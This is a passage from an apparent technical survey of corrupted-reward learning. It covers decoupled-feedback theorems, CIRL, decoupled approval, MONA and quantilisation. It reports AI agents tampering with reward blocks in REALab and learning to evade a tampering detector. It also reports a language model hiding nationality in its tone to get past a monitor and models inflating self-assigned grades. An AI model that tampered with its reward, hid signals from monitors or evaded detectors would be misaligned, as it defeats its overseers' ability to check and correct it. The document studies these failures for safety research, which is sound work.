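Feedback is decoupled if it can tell the agent about the reward of states other than the one it is in. To model this, Everitt and colleagues replace the single corruption function of a CRMDP with a separate observed reward function for each state:

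μ = ⟨S, A, 𝓡, T, R, {R̂ₛ}⟩

When the agent is in state s, the environment picks a state s′ at random and shows the agent the pair (s′, R̂ₛ(s′)). Here R̂ₛ(s′) is what the agent learns in s about the reward of s′, or a blank, written #, if s gives no information about s′. Corruption is now any difference between R̂ₛ(s′) and the true reward R(s′). Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which R̂ₛ(s′) is blank whenever s and s′ differ.

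An observation graph has a node for each state and an arrow from s to s′ if an agent in s can observe the reward of s′. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each node's only arrow loops back to itself. With decoupled feedback, the shower can also have arrows from the kitchen, the hall and the laboratory. The arrows represent information rather than movement, so a robot in the kitchen may be able to observe the attic's reward even if no stairs connect the two rooms.

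The same information fits in a table with a row for each state the agent can be in and a column for each state it can learn about. Ordinary feedback fills in only the diagonal, because the agent learns about each state only while it is in that state.

### Why extra viewpoints are not enough

Decoupling alone does not avoid the impossibility theorem. An environment and its mirror image, in which every true reward R(s) becomes 1 − R(s), can still produce exactly the same reports. If reports from ten rooms all give the shower a reward of 1, they may all be correct or all be corrupt in a consistent way.

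The designers therefore also have to limit the corruption. Everitt and colleagues adapt their earlier assumption as follows:

1. In every safe state, each report is either true or blank.
2. At most q of the other states, the risky ones, ever give a false report.

"Corrupt" has a slightly different meaning here than in an ordinary CRMDP, where a corrupt state gives a false reading of its own reward. Here a state is corrupt if the agent can receive a false report there about the reward of any state, not only its own. This definition suits sensor faults well. Water in the robot's electronics may garble every report it receives in the shower without affecting the reports it receives in the dry kitchen.

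Limiting corruption was not enough for the CR agent when the only information about a state's reward came from that state. Decoupled feedback also fails without a limit on corruption, so the positive results need both.

### Two states, at most one of them corrupt

Suppose the only states are the kitchen and the shower, the possible rewards are 0 and 1, and the robot knows that at most one state is corrupt. In every report it receives, the kitchen has reward 0 and the shower has reward 1.

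| Feedback | Reports in the kitchen (kitchen, shower) | Reports in the shower (kitchen, shower) | True rewards still possible (kitchen, shower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | 0, # | #, 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other pair of true rewards would require both states to be corrupt, which the robot knows is impossible. With ordinary feedback, only (1, 0) would require this, so the robot cannot rule out that the shower is worthless and the sensor is broken there, or that the kitchen is worth 1 and the sensor is broken there instead.

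The decoupled robot was partly lucky because its two sources agreed. If it had observed a reward of 0 for the shower from the kitchen and 1 from the shower itself, either observation could have been corrupt, and the robot would not have known the shower's true reward.

If at most q of the reports on a state's reward can be false, q + 1 matching reports determine that reward. More than 2q sources guarantee such a match, because at least q + 1 of them report the true reward. Two sources with q = 1 don't guarantee a match but can still produce one, so having more than 2q sources is sufficient for learning but not necessary.

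### The learnability theorem

Let Obs(s′) be the set of states from which the agent can observe the reward of s′. The theorem applies to a class of environments with limited corruption and a finite diameter D. This means that in every environment of the class, and for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in at most D steps on average. Suppose that for every state s′, at least one of the following holds:

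- Obs(s′) contains a safe state.
- Obs(s′) contains more than 2q states.

Then there is an exploration policy that learns the whole true reward function in an expected number of steps no greater than

N = 4 · D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³

where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states.

The first half of the proof is the counting argument above. A report from a safe state is true, and so is the majority report from more than 2q states. The agent therefore knows every true reward once it has seen each pair (s, s′), where s is the state it is in and s′ is the state it learns about. The second half bounds how long this takes if the agent chooses all its actions at random.

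1. Some policy reaches s in at most D steps on average. It therefore arrives within 2D steps at least half the time, because a waiting time can exceed twice its average at most half the time.
2. Random actions match that policy's actions for 2D steps in a row with probability 1/|A|^(2D). Every stretch of 2D steps thus has a chance of at least 1/(2|A|^(2D)) of reaching s, and the average wait for a visit is at most 4D · |A|^(2D).
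3. Each visit to s shows the agent a report about s′ with probability 1/|S|, so the average wait for the pair (s, s′) is at most |S| times as long.
4. There are |S|² pairs, and adding up their waiting times gives N.

For a robot that can move to either of two states in one step, the diameter D is 1 and the bound is 4 × 1 × 4 × 8 = 128 steps. The true average is about 8, because each of the four pairs is equally likely at every step. With ten states, four actions and a diameter of 5, the bound is about 21 billion steps.

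The bound is this loose because the agent explores blindly and because the proof adds up the waiting times as though the agent looked for one pair at a time. An agent that mapped its environment and headed for the missing pairs would need far fewer steps, but the theorem only requires N to be finite.

Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could use somewhat fewer sources if it identified corrupt states along the way and disregarded them. For instance, if the shower's report contradicts the laboratory's and q is 1, the shower must be the one corrupt state. Every other state is then uncorrupted, so one report from any of them is enough.

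### The CR agent's average regret goes to zero

Being able to learn the true reward does not guarantee that a particular agent will learn it. Everitt and colleagues prove that the CR agent does well enough under the same conditions:

Worst(CR agent) / t → 0

as the number of steps t grows. The proof constructs another policy with low regret and then shows that the CR agent cannot do much worse.

The comparison policy explores at random until it knows every true reward. It can lose at most 1 per step, so this costs at most N on average. It then switches to UCRL2, an algorithm that Thomas Jaksch and colleagues published in 2010 for MDPs with reliable rewards. Except with probability 1/√t, UCRL2 has a regret of at most c · D · |S| · √(t · |A| · log t), where c is about 42. If it fails, it loses at most t, which adds at most √t to the average. The total regret of the comparison policy is therefore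 at most

B(t) = N + c · D · |S| · √(t · |A| · log t) + √t

and B(t)/t goes to zero.

The CR agent minimises expected regret under its prior, so its expected regret cannot exceed that of the comparison policy, which is at most B(t). Expected regret is a weighted sum of regrets that are never negative. No single term can exceed the sum, so for any environment μ with prior weight w(μ),

w(μ) · Reg(μ, CR agent, t) ≤ B(t)

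Dividing by w(μ) · t shows that the average regret in μ goes to zero. Everitt and colleagues present the same idea as a proof by contradiction.

The prior still affects how fast average regret vanishes. If the agent gives the true environment a weight of one in a million, the bound on its regret there is a million times weaker. In a finite class, the smallest weight gives a bound that covers every environment. An infinite class has no smallest weight, so the argument shows that average regret vanishes in each environment but doesn't establish a common rate.

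With ordinary feedback, the CR agent could lose 5/6 per step forever in the class with six risky states and two possible errors. If the agent could instead learn about all six states while in any one of them, every state would have six sources, more than 2q = 4, and the average loss would shrink to zero.

The theorem covers an agent that treats reports as evidence. Decoupling would not help an agent that only maximised the numbers it received. That agent would stay in the shower if every report it received there read 1, regardless of which state the report described.

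### Four kinds of feedback

Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to ordinary reinforcement learning and to three alternatives that other researchers had proposed.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, the agent watches a person who knows the true reward. If the person chooses one action over another, the agent infers that the chosen action leads to states at least as valuable as those the other would lead to. The choice therefore mostly gives information about states a few steps away.

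An agent can also learn values from stories, as Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison suggested. News reports, novels and fairy tales describe what people do and what happens as a result, and can cover almost any situation. In one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent occasionally receives a careful human evaluation of a situation, for example when the agent is back in the laboratory.

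| Feedback | Where the agent can learn about state s′ | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | Only in s′ | Only if no state is corrupt |
| Watching a person (CIRL) | Mostly in states a few steps from s′ | Often not |
| Stories | Wherever it can receive stories | Yes, if that is more than 2q states |
| Careful evaluation | In safe states | Yes, if the evaluator can judge every state |

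Suppose 1,000 states are arranged in a grid. If the agent can learn about each state only from that state and its four neighbours, each state has five sources, and the guarantee holds for up to two corrupt states in the entire grid. (States at the edge have fewer neighbours and would need extra sources.) If stories about every state are available in every state, the guarantee holds for up to 499 corrupt states. A single laboratory where the agent can ask about every state works with any number of corrupt states elsewhere, provided the laboratory is safe.

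Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and careful evaluation can solve the problem of faulty sensors under reasonably realistic assumptions, but that ordinary rewards and CIRL probably cannot. They recommend combining several kinds of feedback, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

The conclusion about stories is the most optimistic of the four. The theorem assumes reports that assign a specific reward to a specific state, but a fairy tale does not assign a number, such as 0.2, to showers. A program has to translate the story into a number, and if it makes a systematic mistake, it will repeat that mistake wherever the agent hears the story.

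Ordinary rewards also allow some cross-checking if nearby states have similar true rewards, as in the work of Mancuso and colleagues. The reward observed in one state is then evidence about the true rewards of nearby states.

### How one corrupt state can mislead an agent that watches people

AI safety researchers had disagreed about whether CIRL agents are vulnerable to corruption. Some argued that such an agent uses its sensors only as evidence and so has no incentive to corrupt them. Others replied that it observes only the person's behaviour, which depends on the reward, so it is as vulnerable as an agent that observes the reward itself.

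Everitt and colleagues answer with an example that has two states. With the kitchen and the shower in those roles, it works like this. The robot can go to the kitchen, go to the shower, or wait. While it waits in the shower, a person presses one of two buttons, marked "kitchen" and "shower", which affect where it goes next. The buttons have no effect while the robot is in the kitchen. The robot has two hypotheses:

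| | Person prefers | Button pressed | Effect of the button | What the robot sees in the shower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shower is corrupt | Kitchen | "Kitchen" | Moves the robot half the time | "Shower" (misread) |
| Shower is not corrupt | Shower | "Shower" | Keeps the robot there half the time | "Shower" (correct) |

Under both hypotheses, the robot sees the person press "shower" every time and then ends up in the kitchen half the time, so it cannot tell the hypotheses apart however long it waits in the shower. Waiting in the kitchen does not help either, because the person cannot influence anything there and has no reason to prefer one button. All the arrows in the observation graph start from the shower.

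If the robot considers corruption less likely than an accurate sensor, it concludes that the person prefers the shower and stays there. If the first hypothesis is true, staying gives it the maximum possible regret. A robot that considers corruption more likely would go to the kitchen, which is the opposite mistake if the second hypothesis is true.

This supports part of each side's case, because the robot never has an incentive to corrupt its evidence but can still end up permanently in a state where that evidence is false. Everitt and colleagues think a very capable CIRL agent might find a state where everything it observes suggests a very high reward, which would look much like wireheading. They add that their example was harder to construct than one of the corresponding failure in ordinary reinforcement learning, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable. They worked out the observation graph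 informally and leave open whether there is a general way to derive one from a CIRL problem.

### When the error is about the state being judged

The positive theorems are most convincing when corruption depends on where the agent is rather than on which state it is learning about. Such a sensor fault corrupts one row in the table of reports. If all 100 reports that the robot receives in the shower are false, only one state counts as corrupt, and reports in the other rows can outnumber the false ones.

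A mistake that everyone shares can make every report about one state false. Suppose there are 100 states, the robot can ask about the shower in any of them, and everyone it asks overrates the shower but tells the truth about everything else. There are again 100 false reports, but now every state has given one, so all 100 states are corrupt. The theorem would require more than 200 sources, and only 100 exist. The laboratory does not help if its evaluator shares the mistake, because even a perfectly working sensor will deliver the evaluator's false judgement.

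The proof holds for a somewhat wider range of errors than the assumption allows. The majority vote about s′ is right as long as at most q of the reports about s′ are false, however many states are corrupt overall. For example, suppose each of five states misreports the reward of one state, and no two misreport the same one. All five states are corrupt, but every vote is still four to one in favour of the truth.

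Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that handling irrational behaviour by the person in CIRL, or mistaken evaluations by a supervisor, probably requires different assumptions.

Checking rewards with more people or machines does not necessarily add accurate sources. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) discusses AI models that judge the output of other models. Combining several such judges often reduces the exploitation of their errors, especially if the judges differed before their final training. But judges with related training data and architectures can share the errors that optimisation finds, and then each adds another false report instead of correcting the others.

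*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) studies evaluators who are honest in some contexts and not in others, such as people who flatter a user about one subject. If the dishonest evaluators are a majority in some context, the feedback looks exactly as it would if the honest and dishonest evaluators had swapped roles. The best action differs between the two cases, so a learner can't identify it from the feedback alone. This is the problem of mirrored environments again, restricted to one context.

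The paper's remedy is an occasional audit, in which the agent learns the true answer with some small probability in each round. An audit does the same job as a safe state, and it works even when evaluators share a bias because it does not rely on their opinions. Somebody still has to know the true answer, which is easier for an arithmetic problem than for a question about what people should want.

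### When the agent can influence its sources

An agent may also be able to change the people it learns from. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. Over time, the assistant may learn behaviour that makes the user easier to satisfy or more inclined to give high ratings.

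Such changes stay with the agent as it moves. If each state also records the condition of the evaluator, the number of corrupt states becomes very large. If a house has 100 rooms and the evaluator is either deceived or not, there are 200 states. If a deceived evaluator gives false reports in every room, 100 of them are corrupt. The majority rule then needs more than 200 sources, but there are only 200. A delusion box that the agent carries causes the same problem.

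A laboratory with an undeceived evaluator would still be a safe state, but the agent must be able to return to it. If the deception is permanent, the agent can never return to any state with an undeceived evaluator, so the diameter is infinite and the theorem no longer applies.

Another weakness of trained systems is that they may not count votes the way the proof requires. The proof gives each state one vote, however often the agent visits it. Suppose five states report on the shower and only the shower itself is corrupt. With one vote per state, the true reward wins four to one. But if the robot visits the shower 96 times and each of the other states once, 96 of its 100 data points are false. A network that gives every data point equal weight will learn the wrong reward.

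An agent could exploit this deliberately. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter consider an agent whose rewards come from a reward predictor trained on decoupled data. Ideally, the predictor learns in advance to give low rewards for any action that would corrupt the data, which deters the agent from taking such actions. However, the agent may work out that a long enough stream of false data would train the predictor to give it high rewards, and that these later rewards would outweigh the early penalties.

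Making the predictor learn more slowly would reduce this risk, but people would then take longer to correct it when the agent fools it in another way. Everitt and Hutter conclude that decoupled data are valuable but may not be enough by themselves.

### When the agent does not know where it is

To count votes by state, the agent has to know which state it is in. If a fault can also affect this information, the agent may count reports from one broken place as several votes. For example, suppose the robot stands in the shower while its faulty camera shows it the hall, then the attic, then the cellar. It will record three separate reports that the shower is worth 1, all from the same broken sensor. If the camera shows the laboratory, the robot will treat the false report as certainly true. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to deal with corrupted information about the agent's location.

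### A theorem that allows corruption in every state

Uesato and colleagues prove a result that requires no safe states and no limit on the number of corrupt states. They assume instead that each state can corrupt feedback only by adding a fixed amount, positive or negative, that doesn't depend on what the feedback is about.

The feedback in their model is approval, a score for how good an action is in the present state, given its long-term consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, called the query, and learns only from the query's score. This decoupling is weaker than in the 2017 model, where the agent receives feedback about a randomly chosen state.

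Suppose the robot can bake a cake, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score. An ordinary learner receives a score for the action it takes, so it gets 1 for baking and 10 for pressing, and it learns to press the button. A decoupled learner receives a score for an action chosen separately from the one it takes. If it is equally likely to take either action, it presses the button half the time, whichever action is being scored. This adds 5 to both average scores, giving 1 + 5 = 6 for baking and 0 + 5 = 5 for pressing. The difference of 1 matches the difference in approval, so the learner shifts towards baking.

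The general proof concerns policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy π after each query k in proportion to the score times ∇log π(k | s), the direction that makes k more likely. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval and c the amount that the corruption adds. Because c depends on the action taken and not on the query, the average adjustment splits into two parts:

E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)]

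The last factor is always 0 because the action probabilities always add up to 1. The average adjustment is therefore the same as without corruption. Uesato and colleagues also prove that a version based on Q-learning converges to a policy that always takes the action with the highest true approval.

The result assumes a very restricted form of corruption, and Uesato and colleagues say that many realistic kinds do not fit it. If a broken sensor always shows 1, the score contains no information about approval. The result also fails if the corruption favours particular queries. Suppose that pressing the button wins over the evaluator, who then adds 10 only to the score for pressing it. The average score for pressing the button is still 5, but the average for baking falls to 1, so the learner shifts towards the button.

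### Avoiding corrupt states with an advisor

Another approach is to keep the agent out of corrupt states altogether, so that it never needs to learn the true rewards there. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a theoretical post, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor. In a corrupt state, both the advisor and the reward signal become unreliable. In all other states, the rewards are correct and the advisor meets two conditions:

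1. It never takes an action that loses value in the long term or leads to a corrupt state.
2. It has at least some minimum probability of taking a nearly optimal action.

The agent acts on its own when it is confident that an action is safe, and otherwise delegates to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does. The post proves that the agent's average regret goes to zero as it plans further ahead. Such a robot would stay out of the shower because its advisor never goes there, so it would not need another source of information about the shower's reward.

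This theorem does not limit how many states can be corrupt, and a corrupt state may give false information about anything. The advisor takes the role of the safe states. According to the post, its own conditions are unrealistic for people, since they assume an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe.

A related post, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, covers the case where only the advisor sees the reward. It lets the advisor behave arbitrarily in corrupt states, provided that the agent can reach them only through an action the advisor would never take. It also allows partial corruption, in which the advisor only becomes less reliable. In that case, the advisor's reluctance to take the actions that lead there must be strong enough to offset its later mistakes.

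## Tests of separated feedback with trained agents

In decoupled approval, the agent takes one action and receives a score for another. The theorem on this method assumes that corruption shifts every score by the same amount, which may not hold in a world of physical objects. Uesato and colleagues therefore tested the method on neural networks that learn from camera images.

### Apples and movable blocks

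The tests took place in REALab, the simulated world where the distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each in a room. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The agent never needs to touch the blocks, but carrying one away can change its feedback by far more than an apple would.

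The approval scores came from another network, which the researchers had trained on a version of the task with a secure reward. It estimated the long-term value of each action but did not penalise tampering, so any protection had to come from how the agent learned. An episode counted as tampering if the agent's feedback ever differed from what it should have been by more than 10.

| Agent | Feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
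|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Rewards, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | Score for the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | Score for a separate action | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | Score for the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | Score for a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | Rewards the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

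The agent with a secure reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% was probably accidental. The policy gradient agent with decoupled approval did no worse.

Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from using approval, not from decoupling. An approval agent maximises only its next score, so it has no reason to cross the room to reach a block. It tampered when its route to the apples passed a block. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, but it raised the policy gradient agents' true reward by only 0.3, which is within the variation between training runs.

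In a second task, where the approval network had learned to penalise tampering, every approval agent tampered in at most 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling is therefore most useful when the evaluator overlooks tampering and the agent comes across opportunities to tamper while doing its task.

Uesato and colleagues also tried to punish tampering directly. They trained a network to detect it, subtracted a penalty from the reward, and ended the episode whenever the detector was more than 50% sure. On an agent that had not trained against it, the detector caught every episode with tampering. An agent that trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector.

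Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test". If a method fails there, designers should be very wary of using it elsewhere, but success is weaker evidence that it will work elsewhere. The blocks can shift feedback up or down but cannot permanently raise the scores of one action, so the corruption is close to the kind that the decoupled approval theorem allows. The agent can also complete its task without noticing the blocks, whereas a personal assistant has to deal with the person who rates it. In several experiments, the researchers had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples, because agents did not discover tampering when the blocks were too far away.

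The approval scores in the experiments are also accurate by design before any tampering, as the theorem assumes. A more capable agent could break the theorem's other assumption by persuading the evaluator to favour one action. The agents in REALab had little chance to do this, so the results don't show how well decoupled approval would work against such persuasion.

### Independent at each step, but not over time

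The agent draws the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, but from nearly the same policy, and that policy changes during training. The theorem for Q-learning therefore needs a correction.

Take the robot that can bake a cake, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score. Suppose it presses the button 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% of the time in the second. The average addition to its scores is then 9 in the first half and 1 in the second. Nine-tenths of its questions about pressing fall in the first half, and nine-tenths of its questions about baking fall in the second. Over the whole of training, the average scores are

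pressing: 0 + 0.9 · 9 + 0.1 · 1 = 8.2

baking: 1 + 0.1 · 9 + 0.9 · 1 = 2.8

A learner that averages all its scores will prefer the button, even though the expected score for baking was higher by 1 at every step. Dividing each score's weight by the probability of asking that question corrects this. Both halves then count equally for both actions, and the averages become 5 for pressing and 6 for baking. Policy gradient methods do not need a separate correction, because the term ∇log π(k | s) in their update already divides by this probability.

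Uesato and colleagues ran 100 trials in a two-action environment with the same approvals and the same bonus of 10. With the correction, decoupled Q-learning favoured the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 trials. It did so in only 15 trials without the correction, and Q-learning without decoupling did so in none. In the apple task, leaving out the correction raised tampering from 12% to 19% of episodes.

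They also generated 1,000 small random environments in which corruption was larger than the rewards. The decoupled policy gradient agent achieved more than 80% of the evaluator's own true reward in every environment, while the agent without decoupling did so in 35% of them. These agents store their policies in tables, as the theorem for Q-learning assumes. The evidence for neural networks comes from the apple task and the one similar task, with two training runs for most agents.

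### Approval that depends on results

A later method keeps the short horizon of approval but drops the separate action. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to decide on invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrites the application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention of it. It then accepts or rejects the application using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matches nationality but matches the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time.

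Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey an applicant's nationality through its tone. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. The model hardly ever triggered the monitor, and its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using nationality.

MONA trains each step only on its own score, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. A good decision in the second step does not raise the first step's score, so the model has no incentive to pass on a hidden message. After this training, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and they were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality.

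The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In one variant, a frozen model made the loan decision from the rewritten text, and the frozen model's success was the score for the first step. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval, because the model in training can no longer coordinate with its own later actions. But it could coordinate with the frozen model, and it again learned to signal nationality through tone. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when the agent carries it out.

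MONA does not need the theorem's assumption that corruption affects all scores equally, but it does not protect against cheating within a single step. In another of the paper's tasks, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. MONA removes the incentive to write easy tests, but the model could still hard-code the answers to the tests it has. A more capable model might be able to deceive the overseer in a single step.

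The quality of the approval matters too. In a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can block the camera with a box and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original study's data that agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ended up cheating in 91.5% of episodes, while agents trained with MONA ended up cheating in none. That version of MONA used exact approval scores calculated from a policy known to be good.

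Heath replaced these scores with the output of small classifiers trained on examples. The best run never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, while the original experiment used about a million. An agent with so little ability has few opportunities to cheat, so this result does not yet show that learned approval is safe.

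### Language models that grade themselves

A short horizon is no help when corrupting the reward pays off immediately. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a formal condition under which controlling the reward channel is better than any attempt at the task. Observed rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the condition has three parts:

1. Some action always gives an expected observed reward of 1.
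2. Every action that works on the task gives an expected observed reward of at most r, which is less than 1.
3. The first action is available in every state.

Suppose a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, with γ below 1. An agent that always takes the controlling action receives 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the highest possible total. An agent that starts with a task action gets at most r now and the highest possible total afterwards, discounted by one step. The difference is at least

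1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

This is positive for every γ, including 0, so even an agent that cares only about its next reward will choose control. The result resembles Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box for an agent that is certain the box exists. Its second part fails if honest work can earn a perfect score, since control then has no advantage.

To test the prediction, Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds in each of three ways. In the first, an external score of the answer set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. The second and third used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from using the grade as the reward.

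The three tasks were single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising news articles in one sentence. On summaries, the reward Llama gave itself rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed at about 0.05. Llama scored about 0.20 when its rewards were external.

Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average external score:

| Task | Inflation when the grade sets the reward | Inflation when the reward ignores the grade |
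|---|---|---|
| Summaries | About 0.92 | About 0.55 |
| Film reviews | About 0.20 | Near zero or negative |

The incentive therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation on summaries, and the rest was present without it. The scoring method probably explains some of the rest. The external score, ROUGE, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low, and an honest high grade for it would look inflated.

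Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worse on summaries because the task is ambiguous, which makes the certain reward from a high grade more attractive. The limit on grades may be enough to explain the difference, since grades cannot exceed 1 and a lower external score therefore leaves more room for inflation. Inflation did not always replace work on the task. On arithmetic, Mistral still answered 75% of problems correctly while inflating its grades.

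The experiment does not settle whether trained models pursue reward, because Turner's account also predicts that a model rewarded for giving high grades will give them more often.

In the terms of the corrupted-reward theorems, a model whose own grade sets its reward is like a robot that can make its sensor always show 1. The reward it receives then contains no information about the true reward. The other two kinds of training provide a reliable external reward for every answer, which is more than decoupled feedback requires. The comparison shows that a reliable reward works better than a self-awarded one, but it does not test whether a model can learn from several sources when some are false. Africa and Ting also warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades do not affect the reward, for example to influence decisions about deploying them.

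### Using a verified record

Decoupled feedback helps only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. Nik Khah tested whether language models do this in the game with two buttons and a scorekeeper. After round 4, the buttons may swap payouts, the scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither may happen.

The models received the reports and one verified record, which gives the true result of a single round and the result the scorekeeper reported for it. A scorekeeper that starts lying lies in every later round, so checking whether these two results match shows whether the scorekeeper is lying.

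Nik Khah tested three large models on 64 versions of the game, each in four wordings. The models had to answer with one letter and could not reason in writing.

| Model | Honest scorekeeper called a liar, payouts unchanged | Honest scorekeeper called a liar, payouts swapped | Liar called honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16% | 24% | 6–7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 58% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 48% | 0.4% |

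The models nearly always detected a lying scorekeeper but often accused an honest one. The four situations were equally common, and about two-thirds of Qwen2.5-72B's accusations were correct. At the same error rates, about 12% of its accusations would be correct if only one scorekeeper in 20 lied and payouts never changed.

Some of the errors may come from misreading the prompt. When the prompt stated that the payouts had swapped and the scorekeeper was honest, Qwen2.5-72B still answered wrongly 11% of the time and Llama 26%. Read strictly, the rules Nik Khah set before the experiment discount both models' figures for swapped payouts and Llama's 26% for unchanged payouts. Qwen2.5-72B's 38% for unchanged payouts stands, because it made no mistakes in that situation when the prompt stated the answer. The smaller Qwen model's figures also stand.

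Irrelevant details changed how often the models correctly judged an honest scorekeeper to be honest. For the Qwen models, accuracy fell by 24 to 35 percentage points when the record covered round 6 instead of round 5. For Llama, it fell by 21 to 32 points when a later letter of the alphabet stood for "honest". Llama also answered "lying" more often when given evidence of honesty. With unchanged payouts and a prompt that stated the scorekeeper was honest, it answered "lying" 4% of the time. Adding a record that matched the scorekeeper's report raised this to 29%.

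The models also often failed to act on a correct diagnosis. In the last two rounds, the scorekeeper reports on a new pair of buttons, one of which pays. If the scorekeeper is lying, the player should choose the button reported as paying nothing. In games where the models had correctly identified a liar, they still mostly followed the report. The Qwen models chose the right button only 12% to 20% of the time, and Llama 37% to 44%. The diagnosis and the choice came in separate prompts, so a model did not see its diagnosis when it chose a button.

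This set-up gives the models all the information the theorems require. The verified record works like a report from a safe state, and the rules allow only two kinds of scorekeeper after round 4. A Bayesian agent would make no errors, but the models violate the assumption that the agent reasons correctly from its evidence.

Nik Khah did not train the models on the game, so the results do not show how a model would behave after such training. All three models date from 2024, and a more capable model, or one allowed to reason in writing, might clear honest scorekeepers more often. The effect of model size is unclear because the experiment covers only three models from two families.

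### Misusing the channel without an incentive

Corrupting the reward can also interfere with learning when it is not the best way to earn reward. In one task in Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which earns a reward of up to 1. It also receives a bonus for relieving three artificial needs, such as a need to see new views. The bonus at each step is the fall in a measure D of its total need, so over an episode of T steps the bonuses add up to

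(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₍T₋₁₎ − D₍T₎) = D₀ − D₍T₎ ≤ D₀ = 0.75

An extra action resets all the needs to zero. An agent that doesn't reach the goal earns at most 0.75 in an episode, however often it uses this action. In each of 200 sampled layouts, the agent can earn at least 1.46 by taking some route to the goal. An agent that maximised its observed reward would therefore do the task.

Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a standard policy gradient method. They learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action but in only 2 of 80 with it. The agents with the reset action behaved almost at random, yet collected 93% to 96% of the maximum bonus. The frequent bonuses may make it hard to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal, but Metoyer did not test this explanation. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, agents learned the task in all 20 runs, while with a penalty of 0.01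 they did so in only 3.

The corruption theorems concern what an agent can learn about the true reward, which was not the obstacle here. The reward for reaching the goal was always correct, and it made finishing the task the best policy. The agent did not find that policy, so the assumption that a learner finds the best policy for the signal it receives did not hold. This failure may be specific to PPO with these settings, which Metoyer tested on only two small tasks. An agent that explored better might learn this task despite the reset action, whereas in REALab better exploration would make an ordinary reward learner more likely to discover the blocks.

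## Acting cautiously when corruption cannot be identified

When designers cannot give an agent a second source of information about its rewards, the agent can still limit the damage from corruption by not simply choosing the option with the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues analysed an agent that chooses at random among options with high observed rewards. Other researchers have designed agents that expect the worst of anything new, hand control to a mentor, or work in a sealed room.

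### The quantilising agent

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2016 as a milder alternative to maximising. In a CRMDP, a quantilising agent has a threshold δ and works in three steps:

1. It moves at random until it has visited every state.
2. It picks one state from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, each with equal probability.
3. It goes to that state and stays there.

Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt and that the environment is easy, as in their theorem on the CR agent. They no longer need any safe states, so the relevant total is the number of states, |S|.

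Let k be the number of states that reach the threshold. At most q of them are corrupt, so the agent picks a corrupt state with probability at most q/k. In the worst case that state is worth 0, while every honest state above the threshold is worth at least δ. The best policy collects at most 1 per step, so the agent's expected regret per step is at most

1 − δ · (1 − q/k)

In an easy environment, at least (1 − δ) · |S| states have a true reward of δ or more. Using this number for k gives

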